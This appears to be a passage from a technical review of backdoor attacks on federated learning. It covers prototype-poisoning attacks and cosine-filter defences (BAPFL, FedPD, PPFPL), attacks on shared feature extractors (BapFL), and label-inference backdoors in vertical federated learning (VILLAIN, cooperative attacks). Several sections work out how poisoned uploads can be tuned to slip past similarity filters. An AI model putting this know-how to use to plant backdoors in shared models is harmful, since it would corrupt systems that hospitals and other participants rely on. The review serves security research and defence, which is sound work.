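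FoolsGold, a defence for shared weights that the survey describes, gives less weight to clients whose updates are similar, on the theory that attackers working together will send similar updates. Applying the same rule to whole prototypes could penalise honest clients most, because the alignment term trains them to have similar prototypes. A server might do better to subtract the class mean and then look for clients that deviate in the same direction. This could reveal attackers who share a trigger, but it could also flag two honest hospitals that use the same scanner.

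### BAPFL against FedPD and FedPCL

*FedPD* (Tan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence specifically against backdoors in prototype sharing. According to Zeng and colleagues, it uses cosine similarity to aggregate prototypes robustly and encourages the prototypes of different classes to separate. Cosine-based aggregation could reduce the influence of uploads that point in unusual directions. Separation could leave more room between classes, so that a trigger has to move an image's embedding farther to change its label.

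Zeng and colleagues ran BAPFL against FedPD on MNIST. They also ran it against FedPCL, a prototype-sharing method without a special defence, on the image dataset Office-10. FedPCL uses a contrastive loss, which in general pulls an embedding towards its own class and pushes it away from the others. The table gives the results in percent, with those for plain FedProto for comparison:

| System and dataset | Measure | 10% of clients | 20% | 30% | 40% |
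|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedProto, MNIST | Attack success | 87.1 | 88.4 | 88.9 | 91.1 |
| FedPD, MNIST | Attack success | 65.1 | 70.6 | 77.7 | 79.4 |
| FedPD, MNIST | Main-task accuracy | 97.9 | 97.9 | 97.0 | 97.3 |
| FedPCL, Office-10 | Attack success | 72.9 | 75.9 | 78.8 | 81.8 |
| FedPCL, Office-10 | Main-task accuracy | 49.1 | 48.6 | 48.6 | 49.8 |

FedPD's defence weakens BAPFL, but most triggered images still receive the target label. In that sense, Zeng and colleagues fairly conclude that BAPFL can bypass the defence. With two attackers, the attack fails on 35% of triggered images under FedPD, compared with 13% under FedProto. With eight attackers, the difference is about 12 percentage points. Accuracy on clean images is about the same in both systems, so this protection seems to have little downside.

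It isn't clear why the remaining attacks succeed. The poisoned prototypes may pass the cosine-based aggregation and still move the global ones. Or FedPD may remove nearly all their influence, and the trained triggers may fool the benign networks without help from the poisoned prototypes. In the second case, 65% would be a rough estimate of what the triggers achieve alone. Zeng and colleagues don't report how much weight FedPD gave the attackers' prototypes, which would help distinguish between these explanations.

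Going from two attackers to eight raises the success rate by 14.3 points under FedPD, but by only 3.9 on FedProto, where the attack may already be near its limit. This is some evidence that the poisoned uploads still matter under FedPD, but it is weak because extra attackers also help to train the triggers. A run with FedPD's aggregation but without its class separation would at least show which part of the defence lowers the success rate.

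The FedPCL result is harder to interpret. An accuracy of 49% means that the clients' models misclassify about half of the clean images. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, about 6% of images would receive the target label by chance, so success rates of 73% to 82% are clearly due to the attack. But a trigger may easily move images across the class boundaries of such a weak model. Zeng and colleagues give no accuracy without an attack, and no result for an ordinary backdoor, on either system. FedPCL's accuracy is nearly the same with two attackers as with eight, which suggests that the task was difficult even without an attack.

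FedPCL was designed for clients that build on pretrained models, according to its paper's title. Zeng and colleagues don't say which networks they used for Office-10, but if the clients in this test shared a pretrained feature extractor, the attackers had a copy of part of their victims' networks, which would make their triggers transfer more easily.

### Why a poisoned vector can pass a cosine check

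Cosine similarity measures the angle between a client's prototype and the global prototype, but not the direction in which the client's prototype deviates. An honest client's prototype 26.6° to one side of the global prototype therefore gets the same score as an attacker's trigger prototype 26.6° to the other side. In a 50-dimensional embedding space, many more directions lie at that angle, and they all get the same score.

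The attack needs only the sideways component of the mirror image, while the component along the old direction keeps the similarity high. A server can raise the similarity threshold, but this also excludes more honest clients. In the example above, any threshold that rejects the mirror image also rejects the unusual honest client.

The check works better if the trigger strongly distorts the embeddings. A trigger prototype at 80° to the global one has a mirror image at 80°, which would stand out in most systems. An attacker can avoid this by choosing less extreme images for its prototype or by mixing the mirror image with an honest prototype, but the shift per round is then smaller.

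### Encrypted prototypes and two servers

*PPFPL* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combines a cosine threshold with encryption. It is meant for a few large organisations, such as hospitals, that don't want to reveal their prototypes because earlier research reconstructed private training data from prototypes. A trusted institution issues the keys, and two servers, the aggregator and the verifier, handle the remaining work. The design assumes that both servers follow the protocol and don't collude.

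Each client trains its model, computes its local prototypes and scales each to length one. It encrypts them with the verifier's public key and sends them to the aggregator. The encryption is homomorphic, which means the aggregator can add and multiply the encrypted numbers without decrypting them.

The aggregator computes the squared length of every encrypted prototype, and the verifier decrypts only this number. If it isn't 1, the servers exclude the client. The aggregator then averages all remaining prototypes of a class into a reference and computes each one's cosine similarity $s_i$ to it. With a threshold $\chi$, the weight of client $i$ is

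$$j_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s_i < \chi \\ s_i & \text{if } s_i > \chi \end{cases}$$

and the new global prototype is the weighted mean of the normalised prototypes $\tilde P_i^{(k)}$:

$$\bar P^{(k)} = \frac{\sum_i j_i\, \tilde P_i^{(k)}}{\sum_i j_i}$$

To apply the threshold, the aggregator multiplies the encrypted values by random numbers before passing them to the verifier, so the verifier can work out the weights without seeing the prototypes. The verifier re-encrypts the results under the clients' key. The aggregator then removes the random factors, forms the weighted mean and sends it to the clients.

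The length check stops an attacker from gaining weight by sending an exaggerated vector. The formula also ignores sample counts, so a client can't gain weight by claiming more data than it has. But encryption makes other checks harder. A server that sees unencrypted prototypes could look for negative entries, which can reveal a mirror image, but neither server in PPFPL can do this without a further encrypted protocol.

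The reference is also unreliable if the average used to compute it is unreliable. Zhang and colleagues assume that fewer than half of the clients are malicious, but the servers judge each class separately, and malicious clients can still be the majority within a class. In the main experiments, each client holds about three of the ten classes. If 6 of 20 clients are malicious and each sends a prototype for every class, the average for a class contains six malicious prototypes and only about four honest ones (calculated from the published settings). The protocol does not check whether a client has samples of the classes for which it sends prototypes.

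### What the threshold adds to accuracy

Zhang and colleagues tested PPFPL against two ways of corrupting training data. In a feature attack, malicious clients alter their images at random, and in a label attack, they give their images wrong labels. Both attacks aim to lower the other clients' accuracy. Neither uses a trigger or a target label, so these experiments measure general damage rather than backdoors.

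They compared plain averaging with the thresholded version under feature attacks, using 20 clients. The table gives the benign clients' average accuracy in percent. Fashion-MNIST is a collection of clothing images.

| Dataset | Malicious clients | Plain average, no length check | Plain average of normalised prototypes | Threshold 0 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10% | 95.7 | 96.2 | 97.9 | 98.2 |
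| MNIST | 40% | 93.1 | 94.5 | 96.8 | 96.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10% | 86.1 | 88.4 | 90.7 | 90.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 40% | 85.3 | 87.6 | 90.2 | 90.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 81.0 | 81.7 | 83.6 | 83.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 40% | 78.0 | 80.7 | 83.1 | 82.9 |

With 40% malicious clients and no protection, accuracy is only 3.6 to 5.1 points lower than with a threshold of 0. Zhang and colleagues explain that a poisoned global prototype affects only part of a client's training. The client still minimises classification loss on its own clean data, and the server can't interfere with that.

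Part of the improvement may be unrelated to the attacks, because weighting clients by similarity might help even when all of them are honest. The comparison includes no run without malicious clients, so this is untested. The gap between plain averaging of normalised prototypes and the threshold of 0 is already 1.6 to 2.3 points when 10% of clients are malicious, and it grows by less than a point when 40% are. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.5 makes almost no difference, so the exact cut-off doesn't seem to matter against these attacks.

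PPFPL's advantage over defences for shared weights also comes more from the protocol than from the filter. On CIFAR-10 with 20% malicious clients, PPFPL reached 83.4% accuracy and the best of four such defences reached 57.9%, but unprotected prototype averaging reached 79.5% in the same setting. Clients that have to distinguish only about three classes can learn much of the task alone. PPFPL's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from about 83% to 75% as the average number of classes per client rose from three to six.

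Accuracy stayed high even when Zhang and colleagues made 60% or 80% of the clients malicious, far more than their reference prototype was designed to handle. A larger alignment weight $\lambda$ tended to lower accuracy at those levels, but raised it slightly when 20% or 40% of clients were malicious. This supports their explanation that benign clients rely mainly on local training, and that $\lambda$ determines how much attackers can disturb it.

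PPFPL's convergence proof shows that new global prototypes can raise a benign client's loss by at most $2\lambda$ per round, whatever the attackers send, because the alignment term uses cosine similarity, which lies between −1 and 1. This bound is more robust than FedProto's guarantee, which depends on how the other clients compute their prototypes. But the loss is guaranteed to fall each round only if local training reduces it by more than $2\lambda$. With the published learning rate of 0.01 and $\lambda = 1$, the client's squared gradient norms would have to sum to more than 200 over a round of five local steps, which is unlikely late in training, when gradients are small.

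The proof and the accuracy results give little reassurance about backdoors, because the classification loss protects a client's predictions only on images like those the client trains on, which carry no trigger. On plain FedProto, BAPFL changed the predicted labels of most triggered MNIST images while accuracy on clean images stayed high.

The corrupted prototypes should also be easier to detect than BAPFL's. Zhang and colleagues' plot of one round on CIFAR-10 shows the malicious clients' prototypes scattered in a ring, far from the benign ones. Random corruption sends prototypes in many directions, while a backdoor attacker can choose an angle that passes the filter.

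### Attackers who know the filter

The PPFPL rule is explicit enough to calculate such an attacker's effect. If 18 honest clients send identical prototypes for a class and 2 attackers send the mirror image, 26.6° away, plain averaging of the normalised vectors tilts the global prototype by 2.6°. The attackers' similarity to the reference is 0.91, so PPFPL accepts their uploads at all the thresholds Zhang and colleagues tested, and its weighting reduces the tilt only to 2.4°.

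An attacker who knows the rule can choose a better angle. A larger angle strengthens the upload's sideways component but reduces its weight. In this example the best angle is about 50°, which tilts the global prototype by 3.3° in one round. The similarity is then 0.70, well above the highest tested threshold of 0.5. If benign clients follow the global prototype, the tilt can grow over many rounds, and the reference moves with it because the aggregator recomputes the reference from the latest uploads. Comparing each round's prototypes with much older ones might reveal the drift, but honest prototypes also move during training.

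No published experiment appears to test this kind of attacker against a prototype filter. Zhang and colleagues' malicious clients corrupt all their data and behave the same way throughout training. Zeng and colleagues tested the BAPFL backdoor against FedPD, but they describe no changes to adapt it to that defence, so the 65% to 79% success rates come from an untuned attack. They also cite FedRFQ, by Yan and colleagues (2024), as an example of robust aggregation, but didn't test BAPFL against it.

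*Robust-PFedproto* (June 2025) adds personalised layers before each client's decision layer and a three-stage defence against data poisoning. According to its abstract, experiments on four image datasets showed strong robustness to such poisoning. It appeared three months before the BAPFL preprint, and its experiments provide no evidence about an attacker who uses mirror-image prototypes. A convincing test of any of these defences would let the attacker see the aggregation rule and optimise its uploads against it, and would report both the attack success rate and how many honest clients the filter excludes.

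## A comparison case: poisoned feature extractors with private classifiers

FedProto clients keep both their feature extractors and their classifiers private, so Zeng and colleagues' experiments don't show which of the two blocks ordinary backdoors. The effect of private classifiers can be tested separately in some systems for personalised federated learning, in which each client ends up with its own model. Clients in these systems average the weights of their feature extractors through the server and keep only their classifiers private. An attacker can then tamper with the function that computes everyone's embeddings, which is a much stronger channel of attack than a class mean. If private classifiers are a strong barrier, they should stop a backdoor even in these systems.

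### Ordinary backdoors against a shared extractor

The earliest evidence suggested that private classifiers do protect against backdoors. Qin, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Personalized Federated Learning*, tested four ordinary backdoors against six personalised methods, using 200 clients on FEMNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10. One malicious client took part in every tenth of 1,000 rounds and could change only its own training data. The most successful trigger on CIFAR-10 was a faint Hello Kitty picture blended into the image. It succeeded 97.5% of the time with federated averaging and a ResNet-18 network. Under FedRep, where clients share the extractor and each keeps a linear classifier, its success rate stayed below 20%, and those of the other three attacks stayed below 10%. Methods that share the whole model mostly gave no protection.

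Qin and colleagues then checked whether FedRep's shared extractor had learned the trigger. They plotted the embeddings of images from the attacker and four benign clients, and most of the triggered images formed a single cluster. So the extractor did respond to the trigger, but the attack failed because the benign classifiers had never learned to connect that cluster with the target label. In FedProto, by contrast, a benign extractor probably doesn't respond much to the trigger.

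The same team turned this finding into a defence called Simple-Tuning. It starts from a model trained by federated averaging, discards the classifier, and has each client train a new one on its own clean data while the extractor stays fixed. The table compares this with fine-tuning the old classifier on clean data. It gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10 in percent:

| Network | Trigger | Original model | Old classifier fine-tuned | New classifier |
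|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Small grid | 89.2 | 90.1 | 39.3 |
| ResNet-18 | Blended picture | 97.5 | 97.4 | 47.2 |
| Small convolutional network | Small grid | 76.5 | 71.0 | 6.4 |
| Small convolutional network | Blended picture | 76.7 | 77.1 | 13.8 |

Fine-tuning hardly helps, presumably because training on clean images does little to change the classifier's labels in the region where triggered images lie. Training a new classifier helps, but on ResNet-18 it still gives the target label to 39% to 47% of triggered images. The new classifier was trained only on clean images, so the extractor must be giving many triggered images features that this training associates with the target label.

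With the same network and trigger, FedRep's classifiers let through less than 20%. One possible reason is that the clients in federated averaging share a classifier during training, so the attacker's extractor learns to aim for a region that everyone labels as the target. Under FedRep it aims for a region that only the attacker's own classifier is sure to label that way. (This explanation is an inference from the two results.)

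### Poisoning the extractor while holding the classifier fixed

*BapFL* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2024) starts from this mismatch between the attacker's classifier and its victims'. The BapFL attack works on shared extractor weights and is separate from BAPFL, the prototype attack with almost the same name. The paper attributes the mismatch to differences in the clients' data and to the poisoning itself, which changes the attacker's classifier.

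Suppose embeddings have one coordinate, clean images of the target class lie around 4 and all others around 0, and benign clients' classifiers put the border at 2. An attacker who trains its whole network on triggered images can lower its loss by moving the embeddings of those images up to 1.5 and its own border down to 1. The backdoor then works in the attacker's network. The server averages the extractor but never receives the shifted border, so benign clients still label an embedding of 1.5 correctly.

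Ye and colleagues remove the second option. In each local step, the attacker trains its whole network on clean images. It then adds random noise to its classifier and trains on triggered images with the target label, this time changing only the extractor. In the notation used for FedProto, with $g_a$ for the attacker's classifier, the poisoned step solves

$$\min_{f}\; \mathcal{L}_{trigger}\big(f,\; g_a+\varepsilon\big), \qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma)$$

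The classifier learns only from clean images, so its border stays close to where an honest client would put it, and the attacker can lower the loss only by moving triggered embeddings across it. The paper's second measure, the noise, stands in for the benign classifiers that the attacker can't see. It shifts the border a little at every step, so an embedding just beyond the border can end up back on the wrong side. The extractor therefore has to push triggered embeddings well into the target region, where most clients' classifiers agree.

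The main experiments use FedPer, which shares the extractor and trains both parts of the network together. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the clients share three of the network's four layers, and for CIFAR-10 six of eleven. There are 50 clients with uneven class mixtures, two of them malicious. The trigger is a fixed grid pattern, and the target label is always class 2. The success rates in percent are:

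| Attack | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled updates (best ordinary attack) | 37 | about 38 | about 23 |
| Poisoned extractor, fixed classifier | 78.5 | 71.5 | 49.3 |
| The same with noise (full attack) | 94.2 | 80.9 | 58.9 |

(The approximate figures follow from the differences that Ye and colleagues report.) Holding the classifier fixed accounts for most of the gain, and the noise adds 9 to 16 points. Accuracy on clean MNIST images is about 98.6%, slightly higher than under the ordinary attacks.

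The two attackers have disproportionate influence because each round includes only five clients and, once the attack begins, always includes both of them. They supply about 40% of the averaged weights in each of these rounds, whereas Qin and colleagues' attacker on CIFAR-10 supplied about 1% over the whole of training (both figures assume equally large datasets). This influence alone doesn't explain the result, because the ordinary attacks had the same advantage and reached at most 37% on MNIST. A single attacker using the full method also still reached 89.7%.

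### Evidence that the backdoor is in the extractor

These results are easier to interpret than BAPFL's because the trigger is a fixed grid, so it can't have been tuned to fool unpoisoned networks. Multi-Krum, a defence that averages only the updates closest to one another, also provides a rough baseline. With it in place, the ordinary attacks on MNIST succeeded less than 0.5% of the time, so the grid hardly ever makes an unpoisoned model classify an image as a 2.

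Ye and colleagues also tested their attack on MNIST against Simple-Tuning, in which each client discards its classifier and trains a new one on clean data with the extractor frozen. The attack's success rate fell only from 94.2% to 88.7%, while that of the scaled attack fell from 37.2% to 17.9%. The new classifiers had never seen the trigger and inherited nothing from a poisoned classifier, so this is good evidence that a backdoor located entirely in the extractor can work through a private classifier.

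The classifiers resist the attack better when the clients' data differ more. When Ye and colleagues made the class mixtures more uneven, attack success fell to 46.8% on MNIST and 18.3% on CIFAR-10. With the most similar clients, it rose to almost 100% on MNIST and 68.3% on CIFAR-10. Part of the drop may come from missing classes, as in FedProto, because many clients in the uneven splits have few or no images of class 2.

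Keeping a different part of the network private is less dependable. FedBN shares everything except the batch normalisation layers, which rescale values inside the network. Qin and colleagues found that it held all four attacks below 20% on ResNet-18 when the clients' data differed, but gave no protection when the data were evenly spread. Ye and colleagues found its protection negligible even when the data differed.

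Server-side defences for weights could reduce the attack's success rate but didn't reliably stop it. Taking the median of each weight cut the success rate on MNIST to 46.8%, and Multi-Krum cut it to 9.2%. When the attackers limited how far the poisoned step could move the extractor, the success rate under Multi-Krum rose to 70.6%.

### Triggers made to survive personalisation

Fan and colleagues offer a different explanation for why ordinary attacks fail, arguing that backdoors tied to hand-designed triggers struggle to survive in personalised models. Their attack, Bad-PFL, therefore builds its trigger from natural features and trains the trigger and the model to reinforce each other. They report that it outperforms earlier attacks on three benchmark datasets, against various personalised methods and defences. The attack in *Lurking in the shadows* (2024) keeps an ordinary training objective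 but aligns the loss and gradient of the backdoor task with those of the main task. Both designs should make clean training less likely to erase the backdoor, because what the model learns for the backdoor overlaps with what it learns for the main task.

Ye and colleagues reached 94% with a plain grid trigger, which suggests that Fan and colleagues' explanation is too general. A hand-designed trigger can survive if the clients keep using the poisoned extractor and it places triggered images among those of the target class. The trigger may not survive if each client then adapts its extractor too. Bad-PFL is also weaker evidence than Ye and colleagues' result about what a shared extractor can transmit, because a trigger made of natural features may partly work on an unpoisoned model.

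### What an extractor can define and a prototype can't

Let $h$ be an honest extractor and $\mu_7$ the mean embedding of clean sevens. Let $t(x)$ be 1 if image $x$ carries the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker would ideally like all clients to use the extractor

$$f(x) = \big(1-t(x)\big)\,h(x) + t(x)\,\mu_7$$

On clean images $f$ and $h$ are identical, so the clients train normal classifiers and see normal accuracy. A triggered image of any class gets the embedding $\mu_7$, and a private classifier that recognises an average clean seven labels it 7. The attacker needs to know nothing about that classifier. The better it is at recognising sevens, the more reliably the attack works. (The formula is an idealisation for illustration, and a real attack only approximates it.)

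In *SPA*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) train an extractor in nearly this way. Their attacker reduces the distance between the features of triggered images and those of target-class images, rather than training on the target label. They report that the backdoor was still effective 1,000 rounds after the attacker left, while conventional ones typically fade after 100 to 200. Their clients share one complete model, so the experiments don't test private classifiers, but the method shows that an attacker can move the features of triggered images directly towards a chosen part of the embedding space.

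A prototype attacker can't specify $f$. It can only influence which extractor a client learns from its own clean images. On those images $f$ and $h$ produce the same embeddings, so the classification loss and the alignment term each have the same value for $f$ and $h$, whatever prototypes the server sends. The client's own architecture, starting weights and data determine how its extractor responds to the trigger.

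Poisoned prototypes can still move the boundaries between classes, but the attacker can't choose where the victim's extractor places the triggered image, as they could with a shared extractor.

The private classifier can therefore block a backdoor if the triggered embeddings lie in a region that only the attacker's classifier has learned to label as the target, but it offers little protection once they lie among the embeddings of clean target-class images. This suggests that the results of Zeng and colleagues' ordinary attacks are due more to private extractors than to private classifiers, although nobody seems to have compared the two directly in FedProto.

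### The accuracy cost of sharing only prototypes

If extractors are the main danger, a designer could simply refuse to share them. But that can cost accuracy. *FedHPro* compares three prototype methods when clients exchange prototypes only and when they also average the weights of their networks. The third, FedSA, uses prototypes to learn common anchor points for the classes. The Digits data come from four collections of digit images and the Office-Caltech data from four sources of object photographs. Each client has images from one source, and all clients use the same ResNet-10 architecture. Average accuracy in percent was:

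| Method | Digits, prototypes only | Digits, with weights | Office-Caltech, prototypes only | Office-Caltech, with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedProto | 74.1 | 80.4 | 51.4 | 58.3 |
| FedTGP | 74.7 | 81.7 | 52.5 | 59.4 |
| FedSA | 75.0 | 82.5 | 53.5 | 60.6 |
| Federated averaging | – | 78.8 | – | 55.4 |

Adding weights raises accuracy by 6 to 8 points in every case. All three methods do worse than plain federated averaging when clients share only prototypes, but better when they also share weights. FedSA also shows gaps of 7 to 9 points on news classification and scene recognition. The gap in the Digits and Office-Caltech tests is probably larger than in FedProto's original setting, because all clients in these tests have the same ten classes and can benefit from a common model. Clients that each have only a few classes have less to gain from one.

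Sharing weights gives up the small uploads that made prototypes attractive. In the Digits experiment, the weights account for about 98% of the 388 MB that joint sharing transmits per round. Some methods share weights anyway. In *Robust Federated Learning on Edge Devices with Domain Heterogeneity* (2025), for example, every client sends both its prototypes and its updated model.

Sharing network weights along with prototypes reopens a channel of attack that sharing only prototypes had closed. If the clients average whole networks, ordinary backdoors can spread as they do in federated averaging. If they average only the extractors, the attack by Ye and colleagues becomes possible. Sharing fewer layers reduces the risk. On CIFAR-10, sharing six layers instead of seven cut the success of ordinary attacks by over 40% and lowered accuracy by about one point, but the full extractor attack still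 had a 58.9% success rate.

For clients with different architectures, *FedHPro* does the opposite, keeping extractors private and averaging classifiers. An attacker could then move every client's class boundaries but couldn't directly teach their extractors to recognise a trigger. By the argument above, this arrangement should be harder to backdoor than a shared extractor, although the comparison measured only accuracy.

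A server that accepts both weights and prototypes also can't rely on a prototype filter to catch a poisoned extractor. A well-made backdoor leaves the embeddings of clean images almost unchanged, so the attacker can upload genuine prototypes alongside its poisoned weights.

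## Embedding attacks in vertical federated learning

A malicious party in vertical federated learning can influence the classifier more directly than a prototype attacker can, because its embedding is part of the classifier's input in every training step and every prediction.

### An insurer, a wearables firm and a clinic

*Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurance company that wants to predict an applicant's risk. The insurer holds the labels, which are the risk classes of past customers. A maker of wearable devices has activity data on many of the same people, and a clinic has their health records. Privacy rules stop the device maker and the clinic (the feature parties) from handing over raw data.

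The parties first agree on payment, network designs and who takes part, and then use a privacy-preserving protocol to match their records. In each training step, the insurer sends out the IDs of a batch of customers. Party $k$ runs its data $x_i^k$ on customer $i$ through its bottom model $f_k$ and sends the insurer the resulting embedding. The insurer joins the embeddings end to end, and its top model $g$ predicts the label:

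$$e_i^k = f_k(x_i^k), \qquad \hat y_i = g\big([\,e_i^1;\,e_i^2;\,\dots;\,e_i^K\,]\big)$$

The insurer compares the prediction with the true label and updates the top model. It also calculates how the loss $\mathcal{L}$ would change with each party's embedding and returns this gradient to the party, which uses the chain rule to update the parameters $\theta_k$ of its bottom model:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_k} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial e_i^k}\,\frac{\partial e_i^k}{\partial \theta_k}$$

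Each feature party therefore learns which way to move its embeddings without seeing a label or another party's data. When someone new applies for insurance, the insurer sends the applicant's ID to the feature parties, which compute embeddings for the top model. The insurer can't make a prediction without these embeddings, whereas each FedProto client makes predictions with its trained model alone.

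### What direct access gives an attacker

Suppose the wearables firm wants the insurer to classify certain high-risk applicants as low risk. If the first layer of the top model multiplies the joined embedding by a matrix $W$, that matrix consists of one block for each party, and the layer computes

$$W_1e^1 + W_2e^2 + \dots + W_Ke^K$$

Adding a vector $\delta$ to the attacker's embedding changes this sum by exactly $W_a\delta$, where $W_a$ is the attacker's block. The other parties' embeddings don't affect the size of the change. A prototype attacker has no such term to work with. (The matrix form is an illustration, but it follows directly from joining the embeddings.)

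Training also helps the attacker, because the top model learns from the attacker's embeddings together with the true labels and can come to associate a certain pattern in those embeddings with "low risk".

But the attacker doesn't know the labels and can't change them. If it added its pattern to random customers' embeddings, the pattern would appear with both labels and the top model would learn no connection. The attacker has to find customers who really are low risk and add the pattern only to their embeddings. It also can't see $W$, and the clinic's embedding still carries evidence for the true label.

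### VILLAIN

Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe *VILLAIN* as the first attempt at a backdoor in this setting. Their attacker knows the label of one record in the target class, an assumption Zhao and colleagues consider unrealistic, and uses that record to find others in the class.

When record $i$ comes up in training, the attacker sends its true embedding and notes the gradient $g_i$ that comes back. The next time the record comes up, the attacker sends the embedding of the known target record instead and receives a gradient $\hat g_i$. It concludes that record $i$ belongs to the target class if

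$$\frac{\|\hat g_i\|_2}{\|g_i\|_2} \le \theta \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|g_i\|_2 \le \mu$$

where $\theta$ and $\mu$ are thresholds. A large gradient usually means a large loss. If a customer is low risk, replacing their embedding with that of another low-risk customer should hardly raise the loss. If the customer is high risk, the substitute contradicts the label and the gradient grows.

Swapping every record would disrupt training, so the attacker trains a small classifier on its embeddings to choose likely candidates. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 it swaps 14 of the 128 records in a batch. It draws the substitute at random from records it has already assigned to the target class, so that the server doesn't keep receiving the same vector.

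The attacker then adds a fixed pattern to the embeddings of some of the records it has identified:

$$\hat e_i = e_i + M\odot(\beta\Delta), \qquad \Delta = (+\delta,+\delta,-\delta,-\delta,\dots)$$

The mask $M$ selects the $m$ entries of the embedding that vary most between records, $\delta$ is their average standard deviation, and $\beta$ is 0.4 by default. Each selected entry moves by only about 0.4 standard deviations, which would look normal by itself, but the entries all move in a fixed pattern. If they vary independently and by similar amounts, the trigger shifts the embedding by $0.4\sqrt{m}$ standard deviations along the direction of the pattern. With the published settings, this works out to 0.8 for 4 entries, 1.6 for 16 and 3.2 for all 64, which fits the finding that the attack succeeded reliably on all datasets only with at least 16 entries.

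During training, the attacker randomly drops parts of the pattern and varies its strength, so that the top model doesn't learn one exact version. Before planting the backdoor, it also raises the learning rate of its own bottom model. *VFLIP* (2024), a paper on defences, explains that the higher rate makes the top model depend more on the attacker's embeddings.

By default, Bai and colleagues split the features equally between two feature parties, and the attacker poisons 1% of its embeddings. The table gives their results in percent. ImageNette and CINIC-10 contain images, and the last two datasets contain financial records.

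| Dataset | Selected records that belong to the target class | Attack success | Success with a simpler pattern | Success with poorly chosen records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.0 | 100 | 96.5 | 18.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.1 | 98.7 | 23.7 | 16.9 |
| ImageNette | 90.4 | 92.8 | 32.4 | 12.6 |
| CINIC-10 | 93.2 | 99.6 | 64.6 | 9.0 |
| Bank Marketing | 94.1 | 97.8 | 59.4 | 14.4 |
| Give-Me-Some-Credit | 95.2 | 100 | 92.3 | 17.9 |

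The simpler pattern replaces five entries of the embedding with fixed values of 1 and −1. It is much less effective than the full trigger on most datasets. But it also differs in size, replaces values instead of adding to them, and has no random variation, so the comparison doesn't show which of these differences matters.

In the last column, the attacker adds VILLAIN's pattern but chooses the records with ExPLoit, an older label-inference method that works badly when the attacker holds only part of the features. On MNIST, only 12.5% of the chosen records belonged to the target class, little better than chance, and the attack success rate was 18.4% instead of 100%. The pattern therefore has little effect unless the top model learns it from correctly chosen records, which makes VILLAIN a genuine backdoor.

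The attack had little effect on clean records. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.7%.

### Several attackers and generated samples

VILLAIN depends on the gradients that the server returns, so the server can interfere with the attack by changing them. *Cooperative Decentralized Backdoor Attacks on Vertical Federated Learning* (Lee, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that infers labels without these gradients. It relies on several malicious parties working together and knowing the labels of less than 1% of the records.

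Before training starts, each attacker exchanges its raw features with the other attackers it can communicate with. This matters when each party holds only a thin slice of an image, because one slice may show nothing but background. Each attacker then trains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a sample into a short code and can also generate new samples from random codes. An added triplet loss arranges the codes by class:

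$$\max\big(d^2(a,p) - d^2(a,n) + \kappa,\;0\big)$$

Here $a$ and $p$ are samples of the target class, $n$ is a sample of another class, and $d$ is the distance between the codes of two samples. The loss is zero once the squared distance from $a$ to $n$ exceeds that from $a$ to $p$ by at least $\kappa$. A small classifier trained on the codes then predicts which unlabelled records belong to the target class, and the attackers agree on a common list by majority vote.

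During joint training, the attackers replace their features for some of these records, usually 1% of the dataset, with samples from their autoencoders. They stamp a trigger on the generated samples before computing the embeddings. Because the generated samples vary and are harder to recognise, the top model is more likely to rely on the trigger, which stays the same.

The attackers would like the mean embedding of triggered samples to lie as close as possible to that of clean target samples, so that the top model can't tell them apart. In symbols, they want to minimise

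$$\big\|\,\mathbb{E}[h^{\text{pois}}]-\mathbb{E}[h^{\text{target}}]\,\big\|_2$$

where $h$ stands for an embedding. They can't add this distance to the training loss, which only the server controls. Instead they make the trigger very strong, multiplying its background by 20 to 95 depending on the dataset. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, that is far brighter than white, but the server never sees the image. The server's gradients then help the attackers. The triggered records carry the target label, so training pushes the attackers' own bottom models to give the trigger an embedding that the top model reads as the target class.

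In the main experiments, 5 of 10 feature parties are malicious, and all five can exchange features. Lee and colleagues compared their attack with VILLAIN, which they extended to several attackers, with and without a small amount of random noise in the server's gradients. These are the attack success rates in percent:

| Dataset | Cooperative attack | With gradient noise | VILLAIN | With gradient noise |
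|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.9 | 86.9 | 53.3 | 0.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 88.2 | 81.5 | 41.6 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.0 | 89.5 | 67.1 | 2.3 |

Noise almost completely stops VILLAIN but only slightly weakens the cooperative attack. On MNIST, the noise lowered clean accuracy under VILLAIN only from 97.9% to 97.5%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 58.1% to 33.3%, a loss that a server could hardly accept. Bai and colleagues reported that noise strong enough to impair their label inference also reduces accuracy, which agrees with the CIFAR-10 result but not with the MNIST one.

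The attack depends heavily on both the generated samples and the vote. Without the generated samples, its success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 97.7% to 12.1%. Without the vote, each attacker put a small trigger on the records it had selected itself, and success fell from 98.8% to 34.5% because attackers often chose different records and many triggers were incomplete.

Some of these averages come from very uneven runs. On Fashion-MNIST without the vote, the rate averaged 25% with a standard deviation of 50 points. Four runs, one with complete success and three with none, would give exactly these figures. The number of runs is an inference, but the large spread shows that the attack didn't work a quarter of the time in every run.

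Attack success generally rose as the number of attackers grew from two to eight, even though the total area of the trigger stayed the same. But more attackers also hold a larger share of the features, so the increase can't be credited to cooperation alone. A better test kept the same attackers and varied only how many pairs of them could exchange data, and success tended to rise with the number of connected pairs. In a larger set-up with 10 attackers among 20 parties, the most sparsely connected attackers on MNIST and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, could not agree on any record to poison, so they poisoned none.

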